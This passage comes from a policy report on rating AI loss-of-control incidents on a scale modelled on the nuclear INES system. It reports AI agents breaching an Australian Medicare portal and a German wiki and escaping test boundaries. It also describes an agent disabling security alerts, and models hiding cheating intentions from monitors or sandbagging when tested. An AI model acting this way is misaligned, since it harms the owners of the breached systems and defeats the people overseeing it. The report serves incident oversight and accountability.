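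An estimated rate that is wrong by a factor of a few would matter little for INES, whose frequency categories are broad. A measured rate of zero is more dangerous, because a developer could use it to claim that misbehaviour is unlikely. Plans for an outside check on OpenAI's own tests emerged in November. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research group will spend six weeks examining how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and the exploitation of scoring rules.

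A model can contribute to an incident by misjudging a real situation, as in Anthropic's hacking game. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may be less careful with real systems, or more careful because it expects someone to grade it.

### Finding out what worked

Tests of the safeguards themselves are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The models are told to attack, so the tests don't depend on them believing the situation is real, though a model might still deliberately hold back. Evidence about containment is therefore stronger than evidence about a model's good behaviour, and a rater should give it more weight.

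Monitors are harder to test than containment barriers. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on what the model writes, and OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat than when it leaves it out. An AI monitor might also recognise that an attempt is staged and respond differently than it would to a real one.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the rest to be of low severity. OpenAI adds that it could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly and that the model may not repeat the same action every time. Replays could still help with ratings. If an agent never reached the last layer of safeguards in a real incident, engineers could replay the situation many times to see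 how often that layer would have stopped it.

A safeguard that did well in tests may still have been off when the incident happened. Infobae recounts a case at OpenAI in which an agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted a user's request to send no messages as covering them too. A rater relying on a description of the system would have counted those alerts as a working safeguard.

Raters can more easily judge whether a safeguard worked if it had a definite standard to meet. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These written limits let a rater count an alert that took three hours as a failed safeguard, when raters might otherwise disagree about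 whether three hours was fast enough.

### Provisional ratings and ranges

Nuclear raters also work with missing facts. When some details are not yet known, the IAEA recommends a provisional rating based on the available information and the judgement of people who understand the event. The authorities should later issue a final rating and explain any difference from the provisional one. A supporter of AI ratings could reasonably reply that the same practice would cover most of the uncertainty described here, and that raters could state a range where a single level would be misleading.

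This works for facts that an investigation can settle. Logs may show within days whether a monitor was running and how many copies of an agent were active. In a nuclear accident, much of the early uncertainty concerns doses and releases, which people can measure. But estimating the worst case for an AI incident means judging something that did not happen. More evidence may narrow the estimate, but there may never be a measurement that settles it, and the rating could stay provisional permanently.

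A range can express that kind of doubt if it is narrow. Suppose a rater is sure that an agent could have caused a catastrophe but unsure whether one or two layers of safeguards remained. The range is Level 2 to 3, which rules out Levels 0 and 1. If the worst case might have been only serious damage to a few organisations, the range widens to Level 1 to 3. If it might have been only damage that the victims could repair within weeks, the range is Level 0 to 3, and the reader learns nothing because a harmless event can't be rated outside those levels anyway.

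The trial of the 2026 incidents produced ranges about that wide, too wide to show whether the British tests or the break-in at Hugging Face was worse.

A published range should therefore probably cover no more than about two adjacent levels. Beyond that, a rater could give a separate level for each assumption, for example "Level 3 if the agent could have caused a catastrophe, Level 2 if it could have seriously damaged a few organisations". Readers would then see that the dispute was about the worst case, not the safeguards.

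Raters need a different rule for missing records, because a developer could otherwise get a vaguer or milder rating by keeping poor records. If a developer cannot show that its monitor was running, the rater should not count the monitor as a working safeguard.

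## Who assigns the rating, and when

If a developer cannot show that a safeguard was working, someone has to exclude it from the rating, and the developer has a conflict of interest in making that decision. Timing is also a problem, because a rating published in the first days may be wrong and one published a year later may be ignored. Nuclear authorities have had to deal with both problems since the scale was introduced in 1990.

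### Countries rate their own events

Each participating country, not an international inspector, assigns INES levels to events on its own territory. It appoints at least one national officer, an expert who represents its authorities. Participation is voluntary. The IAEA encourages countries to share any event that is rated Level 2 or above or attracts international interest, within 24 hours if possible. When the facts are still unclear, the country gives a provisional rating and replaces it later.

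Each country also decides who rates its own events. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), based partly on a survey of countries that use the scale extensively, recommends that the plant's operator propose a level and get the regulator's agreement, even at Level 0. The operator's proposal should come from staff who do not run the plant. Where there are many small operators, as with radiation sources, the regulator does the rating itself. If the operator and regulator disagree, the national officer may decide.

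This division of work is a compromise. The IAEA wants raters who understand the plant, practise regularly and have the public's trust, but the operator, who may know the most about an event, may also be the least trusted to describe it. A standing committee of experts reviews the events countries report and looks for inconsistencies, but it does not issue authoritative ratings.

National officers also send each other the reasoning behind a rating, which the public does not normally see. Whoever rates AI incidents should probably publish this reasoning, without any details that would help an attacker. The level of the British tests depended on whether the rater counted a volunteer maintainer as a safeguard, and a reader who saw only the number could not know that.

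### Three warnings about using the scale

The IAEA warns countries against three uses of INES, and each would be tempting for AI.

INES does not itself require anyone to report events. Some countries require operators to report only events at Level 1 or above, so an operator has to rate an event before knowing whether to report it. The IAEA notes that regulators may need to know about Level 0 events as well, and it lists as good practice reporting rules that do not depend on the rating. A first report should contain the facts and need not include a level.

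A rating should not trigger an emergency response. INES ratings are assigned in retrospect, once people understand the event. Officials deciding whether to evacuate a town have to act before anyone can establish how serious the event was, and they need to know the weather, the number of residents and the state of the plant.

The scale is also a poor way to compare operators or countries. Practices for publishing minor events differ, raters can disagree about the boundary between Levels 0 and 1, and there are too few events at Level 2 and above for meaningful statistics. Some operators have still included their ratings in performance schemes. The IAEA warns that this creates pressure to justify lower ratings, and that arguments over ratings can then take far more time than the event warrants.

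### Fukushima's rating rose from 4 to 7

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded its diesel generators. The Japanese authorities changed their rating of the accident twice in the next month.

| Date in 2011 | Japanese rating | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Level 4 | Reactor 1 |
| 18 March | Level 5 | Reactors 1, 2 and 3, each on its own (reactor 4 was put at Level 3) |
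| 12 April | Level 7, provisional | The whole site as one event |

Experts abroad had been quicker to suggest higher levels. Three Russian specialists proposed Level 5 or even 6 on 14 March, and a day later the French and Finnish regulators thought Level 6 was possible. A Greenpeace consultant calculated a rating of Level 7 on 24 March. The final jump came partly because the authorities now treated the reactors as one event. The IAEA's later guidance supports combining the reactors when rating releases, because the public is exposed to the total.

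The IAEA believes that raising a low provisional rating or lowering a high one harms trust, and warns that frequent changes can suggest that nobody understands the situation. It bases this judgement on experience rather than measurement. At Fukushima, the effect of the ratings is also hard to separate from whatever else damaged trust. The plant's owner at first denied that the fuel had melted, and the foreign press criticised both the company and the government for poor communication.

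The IAEA has reconstructed what a rater could have known in the first days. The reactors had lost their cooling, which was enough for Level 3 on defence in depth. Nobody knew how far the fuel had melted, so the rating could have been anywhere from Level 0 to Level 5 on the second area of the scale, and from 0 to 7 on the size of the release. An accurate rating would therefore have been "at least Level 3", then "at least Level 5" once it was clear that a core had melted.

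If the authorities first announce "at least Level 4" rather than "Level 4", they can raise the rating later without contradicting themselves. When the level could be anywhere from 3 to 7, the IAEA suggests giving the minimum, explaining that there is too little information for a meaningful rating, and focusing on the state of the plant and the measures to protect people. It also recommends saying why a rating is provisional and when to expect the next one. Ideally the final rating follows within six months, and only when the authorities are confident that it will not change.

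Minimum ratings would suit AI incidents because their known extent also tends to grow. OpenAI was still finding versions of its research model to shut down ten days after it discovered the break-in at Hugging Face.

The IAEA's advice that other countries should not offer opinions on a rating seems less suitable. Its reason is that only the organisations managing the event have the necessary details, but in March 2011 the French and Finnish regulators' estimates for Fukushima were closer to the final level than the Japanese authorities' rating was. Silence from other countries keeps the message consistent, but it also removes an early check on a country that rates its own accident too low.

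### The American classes that do trigger action

American nuclear plants use a separate system for emergencies. It has four classes, each with set actions for the plant and the surrounding authorities. The frequencies below are those the NRC expected for a single reactor when it drafted the system in 1979.

| Class | Condition of the plant | Response | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | A possible loss of safety, with no release that needs a response off site | Staff inform the authorities and take the first steps of the emergency plan | Once or twice a year |
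| Alert | A substantial loss of safety, with at most a very small release | Emergency teams and agencies stand ready | Once in 10 to 100 years |
| Site Area Emergency | Major failures of safety equipment, with any dangerous release confined to the site | Agencies prepare for evacuation and may sound sirens to alert residents | Once in 100 to 5,000 years |
| General Emergency | Core damage under way or imminent, with a possible large release | Residents shelter or evacuate | Less than once in 5,000 years |

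Federal rules give plant staff 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that one exists, and another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. They can work this fast because they compare the readings with a list of conditions that the plant and the regulator agreed on in advance, rather than assessing how serious the event is overall.

An event can score high on one system and not register on the other. Suppose engineers repair a reactor's diesel generators and then discover that the reactor had been without them for the previous month. The event could rate Level 3 on INES, but there would be no reason to evacuate anyone.

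AI developers need a list of this kind more urgently than a rating. It might require staff to pause every run if an agent reaches the internet from an isolated test, and to warn possible victims if an agent has left with stolen passwords. With such a list, OpenAI's on-call staff might have had to pause the run after the alarm of 27 June.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate the events on their short list at once, without requiring anyone to rate them first. Public health has a similar rule. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza in humans, however few people are ill, and they don't have to rate the event before doing so.

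### Reporting deadlines and the record of 2026

The United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Bills in Congress have stalled. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to tell a regulator. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is developing ways for the government to receive reports of breaches and other AI incidents. It is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

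The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines in days for the companies that sign it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
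| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | The state |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| INES, for comparison | 24 hours if possible, voluntary | Other countries, through the IAEA |

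None of these laws requires anyone to rate an incident. They also cover different events than a loss-of-control scale would. California's leaves out most incidents in which nobody is hurt. The EU code's five-day reporting category comes closer, because it includes a model copying its own weights elsewhere.

Disclosure in 2026 often took much longer than these deadlines allow. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The agents got into the portal, which belongs to the public health insurance scheme Medicare, on 18 June, and Australia's government received a report twelve weeks later, on 10 September. In other cases the press reported the incident before the company disclosed it, as when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Google also confirmed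 an incident only after a press report.

A delay of twelve weeks would not necessarily have broken a deadline. California's 15-day period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it would have ended on 3 July only if OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on the day it happened. A company that does not check its records can therefore report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. Anthropic's April breach, for example, came to light only in the company's July review.

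California's 15-day report also goes to the state rather than the victim. The law does not require a developer to tell a foreign government that an agent has been inside that government's systems. The portal's owner would have found a prompt message with no rating more useful than an accurate rating in September.

### Who could rate AI incidents

The developer has the records and the engineers who can interpret them, so it would have to take part in any rating. It also has the most to gain from a low one. It could limit this conflict of interest by having staff outside the team that ran the system propose the level, as the IAEA recommends for nuclear plants. That would not help much if the whole company stood to lose from bad publicity.

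Outside auditors can be more independent if they control what they examine and publish. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which are the main basis for a safeguard-based rating. An auditor would need access to the safeguards' records as well as the agents' transcripts, and a contract the developer could not end because of an unwelcome rating.

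A government safety institute has technical staff and no product to sell. But AISI ran the test behind one of the four incidents in the earlier trial, and it could not credibly be the only rater of its own tests. Funding is also a problem, because CAISSI, the American government's main AI testing body, would have far more to rate than AISI with about a sixth of the budget. Lee and Hedlin put CAISSI's annual budget at 15 million dollars, against almost 90 million for AISI. In the year they cite, American developers released 59 notable models, compared with one from British developers.

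Regulators can demand records and punish a company that withholds them, which neither an auditor nor a safety institute can normally do. But the United States has no federal AI regulator to assign the rating. China's government has wide authority over technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as divided among several ministries and agencies, with no specialised central body for AI safety.

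An international body could keep ratings consistent and would be less exposed to pressure from one government. But it would also be the furthest from the evidence, and states would have to agree to give it access. INES has lasted since 1990 partly because it doesn't require such access; its committee of experts only reviews what countries choose to report.

The nuclear arrangement therefore seems the most practical starting point. The developer would propose a level, and a public body with the power to see the records would confirm or change it. For the most serious levels, the public body could appoint outside investigators. A group of raters from several countries could compare past ratings and publish the differences. An institute without a regulator's powers could confirm ratings at first, but only for developers that cooperate.

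### Incidents that cross borders

A reactor stands in one country, so it is usually clear who rates an event there. An AI agent can run on servers in one country, belong to a company in another and break into a computer in a third. The INES rules for radioactive material in transit are a closer precedent. If the event has actual consequences, the IAEA considers the country where they occur likely to be best placed to report it. If only the packaging or the paperwork failed, the country that sent the package normally reports it.

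Under that rule, Australia would have rated the intrusion into its Medicare portal, and the United States would have rated a harmless escape from a test at an American company. The rule works well for harm, which Australia could assess itself, but badly for safeguards, because the evidence about them would be at OpenAI. The nuclear rules let the rating country ask others for information, but a voluntary request may not be enough when a private company holds it. It would be simpler for the victim's country to assess the harm and the developer's country to assess the safeguards, and to publish both results.

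The leaders of the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It was still unfinished on 11 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were creating a direct line on which each could promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The channel does not appear to have opened by late November.

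The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel. A severity scale could help define the term, just as Level 2 serves as the threshold for sharing nuclear events. But it would not suit the channel's most urgent use. The researcher Christopher LaRoche observes that if American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. That message would have to go out within minutes or hours, long before anyone could count safeguards. Here too, a short list of events that always require a call would work better than a rating.

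Lee and Hedlin see a more basic obstacle in that neither country's leading AI companies currently give their governments the information such a channel would need.

### Penalties, silence and mild ratings

A developer that expects a bad rating to be expensive may prefer not to report the incident. Suppose a public rating would cost it an amount L in lost business and fines, the chance that an unreported incident comes to light is p, and the penalty for having hidden it is F. If the incident does come to light, the company pays both L and F. It therefore saves money by reporting only if:

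F > L × (1 − p) ÷ p

If one hidden incident in five comes to light, then to deter hiding, the penalty must be more than four times what the rating would cost the developer. California's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, which by this calculation would be enough only if the rating cost the developer less than $250,000. A single news story could cost a large company more than that. If a regulator also fined developers $10 million for every Level 3 event, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $40 million to offset the fine alone.

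This calculation leaves out a lot, including the customer trust a company may lose for years if it is caught hiding an incident, and the many engineers who would report a dangerous failure regardless of the consequences. But it shows why tying fines to the rating level is a bad idea. The fines would add the most incentive to hide the incidents that outsiders most need to hear about.

One good practice in the IAEA's survey is that the actions required after an event should not depend on its rating. A regulator could still fine a developer for running a test without a required monitor, or for reporting late, but the fine would be the same at Level 1 and Level 3. The developer would then have less reason to dispute the level.

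Publicity can still harm developers even when fines are kept separate. California reduces this harm by exempting incident reports from its public records law and publishing anonymised summaries. That may bring in more reports, but a scale meant to inform the public cannot keep every name secret. The IAEA mentions the option of publishing low-level nuclear events in periodic batches. In a similar compromise for AI, a public body could release Level 0 and Level 1 incidents each quarter without names, and name the developer from Level 2 upwards. Developers would then fight over the boundary between Levels 1 and 2, so the public body should make the final decision there.

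Ratings can also be too high. The IAEA has noticed that when operators and regulators use INES to settle how serious an event was, the operator may feel pressure to rate it too low and the regulator to rate it too high. A regulator that wants a larger budget or fears blame for missing something has reason to exaggerate. Publishing both the developer's proposed level and the regulator's final one, with the reasons for each, would let outsiders see which of them tends to rate incidents lower and which higher.
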